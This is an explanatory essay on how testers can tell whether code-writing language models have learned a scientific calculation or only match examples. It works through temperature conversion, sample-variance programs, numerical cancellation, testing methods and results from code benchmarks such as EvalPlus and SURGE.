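# Testing whether code-writing language models generalise scientific calculations to new inputs

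## What it means to reproduce a calculation and what it means to learn it

A large language model is a neural network that learns, from a great deal of text and program code, to continue whatever text it receives. Such models can often give the same numbers as established scientific software, such as the result of a unit conversion or the variance of a list of measurements. Only some of these answers come from a method that would work equally well on other numbers, and someone who sees only that the answers match can't tell which ones. The difference matters when a scientist enters a number for which nobody has checked the answer, which is usually why they need the calculation.

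Scientists usually use a library for standard calculations, which is a collection of programs that other people wrote and published. Each program, called a function, has a name, takes inputs and returns an output. For example, SciPy, a free library for the programming language Python, has a function named convert_temperature. It takes a temperature, the scale it is on and the scale the user wants (Celsius, Kelvin, Fahrenheit or Rankine), and returns the converted temperature. In the documentation's example, it converts −40 and 40 degrees Celsius to 233.15 and 313.15 kelvin.

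Testing another way of doing the same conversion requires correct answers to compare against. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* describes the usual arrangement, in which a reference program generates the expected results. A library used this way is called the *reference implementation*, and its outputs count as correct in the test. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, describes the general difficulty of telling correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour for a given input. The tester settles this by deciding to trust the reference, which can still be wrong. SciPy's function, shown for version 0.18.1 in Debian's *File: constants.py*, doesn't check for absolute zero, so it converts −300 °C to −508 °F, a temperature that doesn't exist. With SciPy as the reference, a program that rejected this input would be more physically accurate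 but would fail the test.

### Stating a number and writing a program

A language model asked for 15 °C in Fahrenheit can generate the number without running a program. This is *output prediction*. Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026) test a strict form of it in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, with tools, retrieval and code execution switched off. A model may write out intermediate steps before its answer, but the network still generates every digit.

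The model can also write a program for a computer to run. *DuET* (2026), a paper on working out the expected results of software tests, treats running code as the standard solution. *Program Synthesis via Test-Time Transduction* (2025), a paper on recovering programs from examples, uses "inductive synthesis" for writing a program that should also work on unseen inputs and "transductive prediction" for giving the output directly.

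With output prediction, whether the next answer will be right depends on what the network computes for that particular input. The network consists of a very large number of numerical weights, with no explicit instruction to multiply by 1.8. It may also work differently from one input to the next. A model could remember the Fahrenheit figure for 100 °C, which appears in many texts because water boils at that temperature, but it would need another method for 37.46 °C. That method can be much cruder than school arithmetic. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) traced the arithmetic of several models to a "bag of heuristics".

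Once a model has written a program, the text is fixed, a person can read it, and a computer can run it on any input. Whether the program generalises is then a fact about the program. It needn't reflect the model's skill at arithmetic, since the model could have copied the formula from a textbook.

### One conversion, three programs

Suppose a model sees three examples from the reference implementation: 0 °C is 32 °F, 10 °C is 50 °F and 20 °C is 68 °F. It might write any of these three programs. In each, `def` introduces a function, `c` is the Celsius input, and whatever follows `return` is the output.

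```
def stored(c):
    return {0: 32, 10: 50, 20: 68}[c]

def rough(c):
    return 2 * c + 30

def exact(c):
    return 1.8 * c + 32
```

The program `stored` is a *lookup table*, a set of stored pairs of inputs and answers. It gives the correct answers for 0, 10 and 20. It has no entry for 15, so Python stops with an error.

The program `rough` is a *heuristic*, a rule that gives right or nearly right answers on some inputs without carrying out the full calculation. Murphy and Henderson recommend it for quick estimates in *What's an Easy Way to Convert Celsius to Fahrenheit?* It converts 30 °C to 90 °F, when the correct answer is 86 °F. Subtracting the exact formula from the rule gives an error of 0.2c − 2 degrees Fahrenheit. The rule is therefore exact at 10 °C, and its error grows by 0.2 °F for every degree Celsius above or below that.

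The program `exact` is a *general procedure*, a method that gives the right answer for every input in its stated domain (here, every temperature from absolute zero up). SciPy's function is also a general procedure, but it takes more steps. To convert 30 °C, it adds 273.15 to get kelvin, subtracts 273.15 again, multiplies by 9/5 and adds 32 to get 86. So a model can learn a calculation without learning the library's steps.

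A program can also mix these kinds. It could store the three examples and, for any other input, double it and add 30. It would reproduce every example exactly but be off by 18 degrees at the boiling point of water. So the fact that a model answered with code rather than a number is no evidence that the code carries out the calculation.

### Inputs that tell them apart

A tester needs inputs beyond the examples to tell the three programs apart. A *held-out input* is one that the tester keeps from the model, and from whoever tunes its program, until the final test. If that input is 15 °C, the lookup table fails. The heuristic gives 60 °F instead of the correct 59 °F, an approximation that PrepScholar's *The Easy Trick to Convert Celsius to Fahrenheit* considers close enough for weather.

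Whether 60 passes depends on the *tolerance*, which is how far an answer may be from the reference and still count as correct. If the tester allows two degrees, the heuristic passes at every temperature from 0 to 20 °C, which includes 15 °C and all three original examples.

Demanding exact equality instead would fail good programs. SciPy.jl's *scipy.constants* (2022), the documentation of a package through which programs in the language Julia can use SciPy, has 233.14999999999998 as the kelvin value of −40 °C. Computers hold most decimal fractions only approximately, and a program that returned a clean 233.15 would not match. NumPy, Python's standard library for arrays of numbers, offers a comparison that accepts an answer a against a reference b when

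|a − b| ≤ 10⁻⁸ + 10⁻⁵ × |b|.

For a reference of 59 °F, the default tolerance allows an error of about 0.0006 °F, so the heuristic fails. But the same default is very lax for tiny numbers. NumPy's documentation warns that 10⁻⁹ passes against a reference of 2 × 10⁻⁹, although it is only half the reference value.

A *shifted input* is a held-out input from a range, size or combination that the examples did not cover. At 100 °C, outside the examples' range of 0 to 20, the heuristic gives 230 °F instead of 212 °F, an error larger than any sensible tolerance would allow. A request to convert Rankine to kelvin would be a shift in combination, because every example converted Celsius to Fahrenheit.

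An *adversarial input* is one that the tester picks because a plausible wrong method would fail on it. For example, −40 °C is a good test for a program that might convert Celsius to Fahrenheit by doubling and adding 30, because the right answer is −40 °F and the heuristic gives −50 °F. However, the choice of input is only as good as the tester's guess about the wrong method. A program that returns its input unchanged would pass at −40 and fail almost everywhere else.

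People who test numerical software choose inputs that are likely to expose errors. *SLEEF* (2020), which presents a library of elementary mathematical functions, describes testing trigonometric functions near multiples of π/2, where the sine or cosine can be close to zero and even a small error can be large relative to the correct answer. *CodeARC* (2025), a benchmark in which a model must rebuild a hidden function from examples, automates the choice of inputs with a testing tool that has access to both the hidden function and the model's program and searches for inputs on which they give different outputs.

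### The underdetermination argument

A program may pass on the examples and on every held-out, shifted and adversarial input that the tester could think of. According to an old argument, these results still leave open which function the program computes. Philosophers call this general problem underdetermination, meaning that the available evidence does not settle what to believe.

1. A tester has only finitely many pairs of inputs and correct outputs. Held-out inputs are no exception, since after the test they are simply more pairs.
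2. For any finite set of pairs, infinitely many functions reproduce all of them and differ on other inputs.
3. Each of those functions would have produced the same matches, so the matches give no reason to prefer one of them to another.
4. Matching therefore cannot, by itself, establish which function the program or the network has learned.

The argument depends mostly on premise 2, and the rival functions are easy to construct. If the term k × c × (c − 10) × (c − 20) is added to the correct rule, 1.8c + 32, all three examples still fit, because the term is zero at 0, 10 and 20 °C for any k. At 15 °C, k = 0.01 gives 55.25 °F instead of 59, k = 0.02 gives 51.5, and each other value of k gives another function. If the tester adds 15 °C to the tests, multiplying the extra term by (c − 15) again produces infinitely many functions that fit. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*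 (Chan and Cotterell, 2026) starts from the same fact that infinitely many functions agree on any finite set of inputs and disagree elsewhere.

The best-known version of this problem concerns a person doing addition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) recounts it from Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein. Someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 now works out 68 + 57 as 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person always meant "quus", a function that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All the person's past sums fit both functions. In a passage that Sider reproduces in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, Kripke traces the problem to the person having had "only a finite number of examples". Kripke's sceptic concludes that no fact settles what anybody means by a word. A tester has the narrower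 question of what a program will return for 68 and 57, and can answer it by running the program, but there will always be other pairs left to test.

Even if matches alone don't single out a function, something else might. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* reports the philosopher Larry Laudan's complaint that some writers on science start from a weak form of underdetermination and draw radical conclusions that only a much stronger form would support. It would be a similar mistake to conclude from the limits of matches that nothing could single out a function. The replies below all draw on something besides matches.

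### Three replies and what each one needs

The correct rule plus a cubic term that vanishes at the tester's chosen inputs is an implausible candidate, and Kripke himself calls the quus hypothesis "absolutely wild". One reply is therefore to prefer simple candidates to contrived ones. According to Chan and Cotterell, this requires a prior, meaning a probability for each program before any examples arrive, and a distribution of inputs to determine where agreement matters. Their method obtains the correct outputs for well-chosen inputs until one group of programs that behave identically on a test sample holds more than half of the probability. They prove that the method selects a wrong group exactly when some wrong group started with more probability than the right one and fits every output obtained. In their experiments, the prior came from a language model, and its poor calibration limited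 the accuracy of the results.

The temperature example shows how a preference for simplicity can select the wrong rule. "Double it and add 30" is, if anything, simpler than "multiply by 1.8 and add 32", and the two agree to within two degrees between 0 and 20 °C. With examples in that range and a tolerance of two degrees, the preference would select the heuristic. Which rule counts as simpler also depends on the vocabulary used to write the candidates. The preference also rests on an assumption about how the program was produced. If a model kept revising its code until the visible tests passed, the program could plausibly be a collection of special cases.

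A written program spares the tester some of this guesswork, because the tester can open it. The stored answers in `stored` are in plain view. For SciPy's function a proof takes one line of algebra: (c + 273.15 − 273.15) × 9/5 + 32 is 1.8c + 32 for every c. (Kripke considers the reply that a person might embody a machine for adding, and rejects it on the sceptic's behalf. A tester can take the meaning of Python's symbols for granted, which the sceptic would not allow.)

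Inspection requires a text to read, so it can't help with output prediction unless researchers can work out what the network itself computes. It also requires a statement of the right answer; Chen and colleagues write that correctness requires "a specification and independent verification". The proof must also be about the arithmetic the computer actually performs. For example, when version 0.18.1 of SciPy's function converts 10⁻²⁰ °C from Celsius to Celsius, it adds 273.15 and then subtracts it. These steps cancel exactly on paper, but the computer loses the tiny number in rounding and returns 0, so they cancel only within a tolerance.

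No general method can provide such proofs for all programs. Henry Gordon Rice's theorem of 1953 implies that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every pair of programs, whether they agree on every input. Particular pairs can still be proved to agree, as with the conversion, but this may not be possible for a long program.

The remaining reply is to deny premise 2: if the domain is finite and the tester tries all of it, no untested inputs remain on which rival functions could differ. Zimmermann (2020), in *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Single Precision*, did this for functions that take one number in a common 32-bit format. He compared the libraries' results for all 4,278,190,080 ordinary values in the format with those of a reference library that guarantees correct rounding. A complete check like this requires a trustworthy reference for every input and a domain small enough to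 finish. A function of two such numbers already has about 18 billion billion possible inputs. When a complete check isn't feasible, random held-out inputs can bound how often a program errs, provided that later inputs come from the same source. A search for the worst case gives less assurance. For two-input functions and for formats with more digits, *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Single, Double, Extended Double and Quadruple Precision* reports the largest errors that a search algorithm could find, but the true worst errors may be larger.

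## Four programs for the variance that agree on the examples

The temperature formula is easy to check by eye. The sample variance takes only a few more steps, but a program can follow a correct formula for it and still return an impossible number. The sample variance measures how widely a list of numbers is spread. It is the sum of the squared differences between each number and the mean, divided by n − 1, where n is how many numbers are in the list. For 4, 7, 13 and 16, the mean is 10 and the squared differences are 36, 9, 9 and 36. These add up to 90, and 90 divided by 3 is 30. The reference implementation here is a library function that also returns 30, such as `variance` in Python's statistics module.

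Suppose a model sees three examples from the reference: the whole numbers from 1 to 23 have a variance of 46, those from 1 to 35 have 105, and those from 1 to 47 have 188. An answer passes if it is within 5% of the reference, a tolerance that some scientific problem sets use. The model might write any of these programs, in which `xs` is the list and `len(xs)` is n:

```
def table(xs):
    answers = {tuple(range(1, 24)): 46,
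               tuple(range(1, 36)): 105,
               tuple(range(1, 48)): 188}
    return answers[tuple(xs)]

def divide_by_n(xs):
    mean = sum(xs) / len(xs)
    return sum((x - mean) ** 2 for x in xs) / len(xs)

def one_pass(xs):
    total = squares = 0.0
    for x in xs:
        total += x
        squares += x * x
    return (squares - total * total / len(xs)) / (len(xs) - 1)

def two_pass(xs):
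    mean = sum(xs) / len(xs)
    return sum((x - mean) ** 2 for x in xs) / (len(xs) - 1)
```

The program `table` is a lookup table of the three lists. Python's `range(1, 24)` stops at 23. The program `divide_by_n` has the wrong divisor. This is an easy mistake because n is the right divisor when the list is a whole population rather than a sample, and NumPy's variance function uses n by default. The program `one_pass` adds up the numbers and their squares as it reads them, then calculates the sum of the squared differences from the mean as the sum of the squares minus the squared sum divided by n. It reads the data only once, which helps when there is too much to keep in memory. The program `two_pass` goes through the list once for the mean and again for the differences.

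All four pass on all three examples. For `divide_by_n` the answers are 44, 102 and 184, each within 5% of the reference. New inputs separate the programs:

| Program | 1, 2, 3, …, 23 (example) | 2, 4, 6, …, 46 | 4, 7, 13, 16 | 4, 7, 13, 16, each plus 10⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 46 | 184 | 30 | 30 |
| `table` | 46 | error | error | error |
| `divide_by_n` | 44 | 176 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| `one_pass` | 46 | 184 | 30 | −170.67 |
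| `two_pass` | 46 | 184 | 30 | 30 |

`table` fails on any new list. `divide_by_n` returns (n − 1)/n of the right answer, so its relative error is exactly 1/n, whatever the numbers are. With a 5% tolerance, it therefore passes on every list of 20 or more numbers, including the 23 even numbers up to 46. Switching to NumPy's default tolerance only raises that limit to about 100,000 numbers. A short list is a better test, since the error is 25% with four numbers and 50% with two.

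### How a correct formula gives a negative variance

A variance is an average of squares, so it can't be negative. The formula in `one_pass` is correct as algebra, and the program returns exactly 30 for 4, 7, 13 and 16. Adding 10⁹ to each number doesn't change their spread, so the answer should still be 30.

Computers usually do this kind of arithmetic in double precision, a format that keeps about 16 significant decimal digits. The sums in `one_pass` now have 19 digits. Around 4 × 10¹⁸, the format can represent only every 512th whole number, and the calculation goes wrong as follows:

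1. The exact sum of the squares is 4,000,000,080,000,000,490.
2. The exact squared sum, divided by 4, is 4,000,000,080,000,000,400. The difference is 90, which would give the right variance.
3. The computer can't store either number. It rounds each square and each running total, and its sum of squares ends up as 4,000,000,080,000,000,000.
4. It also rounds the squared sum, and after dividing by 4 it has 4,000,000,080,000,000,512.
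5. Subtracting gives −512, and −512 divided by 3 is −170.67.

Both large numbers are accurate to about one part in 10¹⁶. The subtraction removes the digits that they share, and what remains consists mostly of rounding error. Numerical analysts call this *catastrophic cancellation*. The program `two_pass` avoids it by subtracting the mean first, so that it squares 6 and 3 instead of numbers around a billion. (The exact wrong answer depends on how the program adds. Since version 3.12, Python's built-in `sum` compensates for rounding, and the same formula written with it returns 0 for this list.)

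The error grows about a hundredfold each time the added constant grows tenfold, because the squares grow that fast. With 10⁸ instead of 10⁹, `one_pass` returns 29.33, which is off by 2.2% and passes at a 5% tolerance. Scientists work with lists like these. Many computers record time as seconds since the start of 1970, now about 1.8 billion, so a few readings taken seconds apart are enough to trigger the failure.

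### What random tests can establish

A tester who hasn't thought of cancellation might draw random lists and compare each answer with the reference. Suppose a program fails on a fraction p of the inputs from some source, and the tester draws N of them independently. The chance that all N pass is (1 − p)ᴺ, which is at most e^(−pN). If p were 3/N or more, this chance would be at most e⁻³, or just under 5%. So if all N pass, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/N, which is 1% for 300 passes and 0.1% for 3,000.

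By the same calculation, if the inputs that trigger a fault have probability p, a tester needs about 3/p tests for a 95% chance of drawing at least one of them. A fault that affects one input in a million takes about three million tests. The derivation requires fresh inputs, so if somebody repairs the program after a failure and reruns the old inputs, passing those tests no longer supports the bound.

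The bound also holds only for the source the tester drew from. Suppose the lists contain ten whole numbers between 0 and 100. `one_pass` will pass a million tests, and it does fail on fewer than three such lists in a million. But a scientist who gives it timestamps taken a few seconds apart could get a wrong answer almost every time. If a new source makes no input more than k times as likely as the old one did, the failure rate is at most k times as high. The old source never produces timestamps, so no value of k works, and the million passes give no bound on the failure rate for timestamps.

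Drawing larger numbers doesn't necessarily help, because `one_pass` loses accuracy when the numbers are close together relative to their size. Four numbers drawn independently between 0 and 10¹² will nearly always be far apart. By a rough estimate, fewer than one such list in a billion billion would give an error above 5%. At 3/p, random testing would need more than three billion billion lists, while a tester who suspects cancellation needs only one list of large numbers that are close together.

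### Comparing programs and checking relations

Working out the correct variance by hand is practical for four numbers but not for thousands of generated lists. *Differential testing* instead runs two implementations on the same generated inputs and flags every disagreement. But two programs that share a mistake will still agree, so comparing `one_pass` with another program that uses the same formula could miss the cancellation.

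A tester can also find faults without a second program. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed deriving new tests from those a program has already passed. One of their examples is Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations. Swapping two equations can't change the solution, but a faulty program may take different steps after the swap and return a different answer. The tester then knows the program is wrong without knowing the right solution. Software testers call a rule like "swapping two equations doesn't change the solution" a *metamorphic relation*.

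Adding a constant to every number must leave the variance unchanged. The program `one_pass` breaks this relation because its answer changes from 30 to −170.67, and the tester can see this without a reference. But `divide_by_n` satisfies the relation, and it also passes if the tester reorders the list, or doubles every number and expects four times the variance.

One relation that does expose the wrong divisor compares the variance of a list with the variance of the same list written out twice. The sum of squared differences doubles from 90 to 180 and the divisor goes from 3 to 7, so the sample variance should fall from 30 to about 25.7. The program `divide_by_n` returns 22.5 for both lists. But to state this relation, the tester must already know that the divisor is n − 1. Someone who believed it was n would expect the variance to stay the same and would reject the correct program.

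A relation that holds in algebra can also fail on a computer even when the program is correct. Around 10¹⁷, neighbouring numbers in double precision are 16 apart. If the tester adds 10¹⁷ to 4, 7, 13 and 16, the computer stores the first two as 10¹⁷ and the other two as 10¹⁷ + 16. The variance of the stored numbers is about 85, so even a perfect program would fail the test. The tester has to choose a constant large enough to expose cancellation but small enough to leave the data intact.

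### What added tests did to published scores

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, gave an early measure of how many programs that pass a benchmark's tests fail on extra inputs. Their system, EvalPlus, extends HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python tasks with an average of 9.6 tests each. EvalPlus gave ChatGPT each task's reference solution and asked for difficult inputs, which produced about 30 per task. It then generated about 1,000 more by making small changes to these, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. It judged programs by differential testing, which compares their outputs with the reference solution's. The average rose to 764.1 tests per task.

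Scores fell for almost all of the 26 models. GPT-4 solved 88.4% of the tasks on the original tests and 76.2% on the extended ones, while ChatGPT fell from 73.2% to 63.4%. Two openly available models that had scored no higher than ChatGPT on the original tests scored higher than it on the extended ones. In one task, a program had to find the items common to two lists and return them in sorted order. ChatGPT's program sorted them and then converted the result to a set, a Python type that doesn't keep items in order. It passed every original test, but failed when both lists were 6, 8, 1.

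The choice of inputs mattered far more than the number. Liu and colleagues cut the extended tests to about 16 per task on average, and GPT-4 scored 78.0%, close to its 76.2% on the full collection. When they kept only enough tests to run the same branches of the reference solution's code as the full collection, about 11 per task, it scored 86.0%. The most useful tests were adversarial inputs on which other models' programs had already failed, rather than inputs a tester guessed would cause failures.

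Later models show the same weakness. *OJBench* (2025), a benchmark of programming-competition problems, reports that every model, including the reasoning models o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scores lower as the number of tests increases. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) moves from short functions to SWE-bench Verified, 500 tasks in which a model must fix a reported problem in real Python software. It used a language model to write plausible but wrong fixes that passed the existing tests, and then to write tests that reject them. The strengthened tests rejected 19.8% of the fixes that had previously passed (2,184 of 11,041). The leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, moving it from first place to fifth.

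The most recent repeat, *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8, GPT-5.5 and 5.6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It examined 4,487 passing solutions from five software benchmarks and rejected 1,545 of them (34.4%), which lowered the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%. One rejected program copied values from one array into chosen positions in another. It failed when both were the same array, a case the original tests never included.

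Without one benchmark, DeepSWE, which accounts for 1,240 of the rejections, the 34.4% falls to 18.6%. Language models also wrote the tests and judged whether each task required the tested behaviour, so the count depends on how the models read the task descriptions. On SWE-bench Verified, Yao and colleagues rejected only 7.6% of passing solutions, compared with 19.8% in *SWE-ABS*. They tested a newer model, which may have made fewer mistakes. They also argue that the tests in *SWE-ABS* can penalise choices that a task leaves open, because those tests take their expected results from the reference solution.

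When a task doesn't say how to handle an input, a differential test that requires the same response as the reference solution checks only whether the program imitates the reference. For example, a list containing a single number has no sample variance, because the divisor is zero. One library may stop with an error while another returns a special "not a number" value. To exclude invalid inputs, Liu and colleagues attached explicit conditions to 83 of the tasks, such as "n must be greater than zero", and discarded generated inputs that broke them. Yao and colleagues wrote their tests from the task description and used the reference solution only to confirm the expected result.

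### When the reference is wrong

If the library itself used the formula in `one_pass`, differential testing would report `two_pass` as faulty on the billion-sized numbers. The tester can settle the disagreement by calculating the variance independently. For the four numbers with 10⁹ added to each, exact integer arithmetic gives 30. For inputs that aren't whole numbers, the tester can use a calculation with many more digits. The tester can then replace the reference, or limit the test to inputs on which it is accurate. Widening the tolerance until both programs pass would be a mistake, because a tolerance that accepts −170.67 in place of 30 would also let other large errors pass.

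Faulty references are common enough to affect benchmarks. Liu and colleagues wrote their own solutions to the HumanEval tasks, compared them with the reference solutions and found defects in 18 of the references, or 11%. Ten of these had faulty logic. One was meant to check whether a date was valid, but a missing pair of brackets made it reject 31 December 1999. None of the original tests had revealed this error. Tests can also be wrong when the reference is correct. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on the quality of model-written code, describes OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions.

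Widely used scientific libraries also contain such errors. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, had a language model read the code and documentation of 100 Python packages, propose properties that every output should have, and search for inputs that broke them. The model found that NumPy's random number generator for the Wald distribution, which should never return a negative value, sometimes did so because of catastrophic cancellation. NumPy's maintainers accepted a correction.

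When code breaks a property, someone still has to judge whether that is a bug. Two of the researchers reviewed 50 of the model's bug reports and accepted 56% as real bugs. The model had also reported that a function for the date of Easter returned days other than Sunday, but the maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function can give dates in the older Julian calendar. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026) describes a similar search with the newer Claude Opus 5. Developers confirmed 14 new bugs across 77 targets in system software, but only 5 across 240 targets in databases.

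## Predicting what a program will output without running it

When a model predicts a program's output, the tester can judge only the model's answers, and can check them by running the program. Such predictions are of practical interest to scientists because some simulations take hours. Scientists already train neural networks, called *surrogate models*, to approximate the results of one particular simulation quickly. In *SURGE*, Lyu, Huang and Liang (2025) tested whether general language models could be surrogates for almost any code.

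### The tasks and scores in SURGE

SURGE contains 1,160 problems in eight groups. In the 150 scientific problems, a model must predict the output of programs that solve differential equations, minimise functions or break a signal into its frequencies. Another 150 use slow algorithms, such as trying every route to find the shortest round trip through several cities. The other groups contain short programs in seven languages, solutions to competition problems, software projects with several files, programs with bugs, C++ code whose output depends on the compiler settings, and mathematical proofs written for a proof-checking program.

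Lyu and colleagues wrote the scientific and slow programs by hand, using textbook material. For several other groups of programs, they had a language model turn existing code into complete programs, which they then checked and corrected. They also removed comments and other text that could give away the output.

The scoring requires an exact match for short programs and competition solutions. For numerical simulations, it uses the relative error, |p − q| / |p|, where p is the correct output and q is the predicted output. For sorting, it measures how closely the predicted order matches the correct one. A score of 60 on the scientific problems therefore doesn't mean that 60% of the answers were right.

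The study tested 21 models. Each had to give only the answer, reason before answering, or reason after seeing a few worked examples. The table shows scores out of 100 for two of the stronger models, without worked examples.

| Group | Problems | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answer only | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reasoning first | GPT-4o, answer only | GPT-4o, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition solutions | 150 | 81.6 | 82.2 | 66.5 | 79.6 |
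| Projects with several files | 60 | 57.3 | 62.3 | 49.1 | 53.7 |
| Scientific computing | 150 | 61.6 | 63.4 | 53.2 | 48.6 |
| Slow algorithms | 150 | 35.3 | 40.7 | 34.4 | 28.4 |
| C++ under different settings | 200 | 12.9 | 18.2 | 14.8 | 14.2 |
| Proof checking | 150 | 17.9 | 34.0 | 22.0 | 27.9 |

Reasoning before answering raised GPT-4o's accuracy on short Python programs from 60% to 92%. On the scientific problems, it raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy by less than two points and lowered GPT-4o's by almost five. A likely reason is that many of these programs take far more steps than a model can write out in a reply. Among the slow algorithms, accuracy fell as running time rose, and even the best models got almost nothing right on programs that ran for more than a second.

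The proof-checking results show that a score can reveal little about a model's method. The smallest model, Qwen 2.5 with half a billion weights, scored 42.4 when it gave only the answer, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 17.9. Half of the proofs were correct. According to Lyu and colleagues, small models tended to assume that everything was correct, while stronger models looked for errors and often reported ones that weren't there.

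Lyu and colleagues used this same group in their training experiment. They trained models of four sizes, from 0.5 to 7 billion weights, to predict the proof checker's error messages for incorrect proofs. Accuracy rose with model size and the amount of training, and the larger models learned faster and kept improving for longer. But the experiment involved only this kind of task, so it provides little evidence about shifted inputs or numerical programs.

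### A differential equation whose answer prints as zero

One scientific problem in SURGE concerns the equation dy/dt = −y, which describes a quantity that shrinks at a rate proportional to its size, as a radioactive sample does. The program uses Euler's method, which replaces the smooth curve with short straight steps. It starts at y = 12, takes steps of 0.36, and stops just before time 74. In simplified form, it does this:

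```
y = 12
for step in range(205):
    y = y + 0.36 * (-y)
print(f"{y:.4f}")
```

Each step multiplies y by 0.64, so its values are 12, 7.68, 4.9152 and so on. After 205 steps y is about 2 × 10⁻³⁹. The program prints four decimal places, so the output is 0.0000.

A model could get this answer by carrying out all 205 steps, or by knowing that the solution of this equation decays towards zero and that time 74 is very late. The exact solution, 12e⁻⁷⁴, is about 9 × 10⁻³² and would also print as 0.0000. Held-out inputs with a different starting value or a later end time would not show which method the model used. SURGE's relative error is undefined here because it would require division by zero.

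A better test changes the step size to 2.5. Each step then multiplies y by −1.5, so y alternates in sign and grows in magnitude. After 29 steps the program prints about −1.5 million. Someone who knows the equation but doesn't follow the code would still answer zero.

Sometimes the shortcut is safer than working through the steps. In another problem, a program searches for the minimum of (x − 3)² + 5, starting at −10. The command specifies a very small step size and a maximum of 100 steps. The program reads both settings but never uses them, and instead runs with its built-in values and prints 3.000. A model that recognises the lowest point of the curve answers correctly without following any of the code, while a model that correctly worked through 100 steps at the requested size would answer −7.641. A third program performs 144,480 temperature updates to simulate heat flowing along a rod,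 but prints only the positions of 170 evenly spaced points.

These are a few examples out of 150. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that a model can solve the simple minimisation problem from general knowledge. They also included the Rosenbrock function, a standard test for minimisation programs, where the output depends heavily on the starting point and step size. The scientific score combines both kinds of problem, so it can't show how often a model followed the code.

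Something similar may have happened with the competition solutions, which a language model had graded from 1 to 5 for difficulty. Scores generally fell from level 1 to level 4, then rose slightly at level 5. Lyu and colleagues suggest that the hardest programs often compute something simple in a complicated way, so a model that recognises the purpose can skip the details. They did not test this explanation. A direct test would change what a familiar program does while leaving its code looking much the same.

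### Familiar algorithms with altered code

La Malfa, Weinhuber and colleagues (2024), in *Code Simulation Challenges for Large Language Models*, ran this kind of test on five well-known algorithms. They took the most common version of each on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and removed function names that would identify the algorithm. They also wrote a variation of each with the same length and complexity but a different result. For example, one classic program adds the whole numbers from 1 to n, which gives 55 when n = 10. Its variation adds the even numbers and subtracts the odd ones, which gives 5.

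A model that recognises the program and recalls what such programs do will answer 55 for both versions, while one that follows the instructions will answer 55 for the classic version and 5 for the other. Both models get the classic version right, so testing that version alone can't distinguish them. The two versions involve about the same number of steps, so program length can't explain why a model succeeds on one and fails on the other.

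GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B accurately predicted the outputs of all the classic algorithms, but their accuracy dropped significantly on variations of them. Telling the models to simulate the code line by line and report the variables helped in almost every case, but only slightly. So at least part of their score on the classic algorithms came from recognising them.

The method has limits. A variation might be harder for some other reason, since alternating between adding and subtracting leaves more room for sign errors. A correct answer doesn't prove that the model took every step, because the variation also has a shortcut (for even n, the answer is n/2). An input is useful only if the classic program and the variation return different outputs for it. For example, another variation tests whether n + 1 is prime instead of n. Both programs return "no" at n = 8, since neither 8 nor 9 is prime,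 but at n = 10 only the variation returns "yes".

Sorting programs are especially easy to predict without following the code, because every correct one returns the same list for a given input. La Malfa and colleagues tested eight sorting routines on lists of 10 to 40 numbers. GPT-3.5 wrote much less for long lists than for shorter ones. It stopped simulating the routine and just gave the numbers in order, which they call "lazy execution", and it was accurate on lists of 40.

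The experiments also varied the length of programs and the number of loops. GPT-4 and Llama 3 reliably followed simple programs of 10 to 50 lines that added, subtracted and copied values, while weaker models failed on even the shortest. Loops inside loops were harder. Each extra level adds little text but multiplies the number of steps, so three levels of ten repetitions each make 1,000 steps. Accuracy dropped most sharply beyond two levels. The final results always stayed between −1,024 and 1,024, so large numbers were not the cause.

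### An argument that works for every shape

A tester can hope to expose most shortcuts by choosing better inputs, but in *Can LLMs Implicitly Learn Numeric Parameter Constraints in Data Science APIs?* (2024), Deng, Xia and colleagues found one that no choice of input would expose. They studied 28 functions from NumPy and PyTorch, a library for building neural networks. The models had to supply arguments, the values passed to a function, that obeyed each function's numerical rules.

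The function `reshape` arranges the numbers in an array into a new shape. The new dimensions must have the same product as the old ones. In one problem the array measures 11 × 8 × 5 × 6 × 3, which makes 7,920 numbers, and the new shape must begin with 2. The answer 3, 10, 6, 22 is valid because 2 × 3 × 10 × 6 × 22 is also 7,920. Deng and colleagues made the problems harder by adding dimensions. They also chose a first dimension that wasn't one of the old ones, so that a model couldn't copy the old shape.

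The other models' accuracy fell sharply as the number of dimensions rose, but GPT-4-Turbo's stayed steady. It nearly always answered −1, which makes the library calculate the missing dimension. In the example, the library would produce a 2 × 3,960 array. When Deng and colleagues counted only the answers without −1, GPT-4-Turbo also performed poorly.

The answer −1 is valid for every problem of this kind, including unseen arrays of any size. It may be a good answer for a user who only needs working code, but the library does all the arithmetic, so the score doesn't show whether GPT-4-Turbo can do it. Testing more held-out inputs would only add passes. To find out, the tester has to read the answers or change the question, for example by forbidding −1.

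The opposite problem arises when a model can choose its own inputs, because it may choose familiar ones. Deng and colleagues also asked DeepSeek Coder 33B to write complete programs, including the input array. When the model's output had little randomness, nearly all the programs were valid for almost every function. Many used arrays of 3 × 224 × 224, a standard size for images in machine learning, so these results are only weak evidence that the model can handle unusual sizes.

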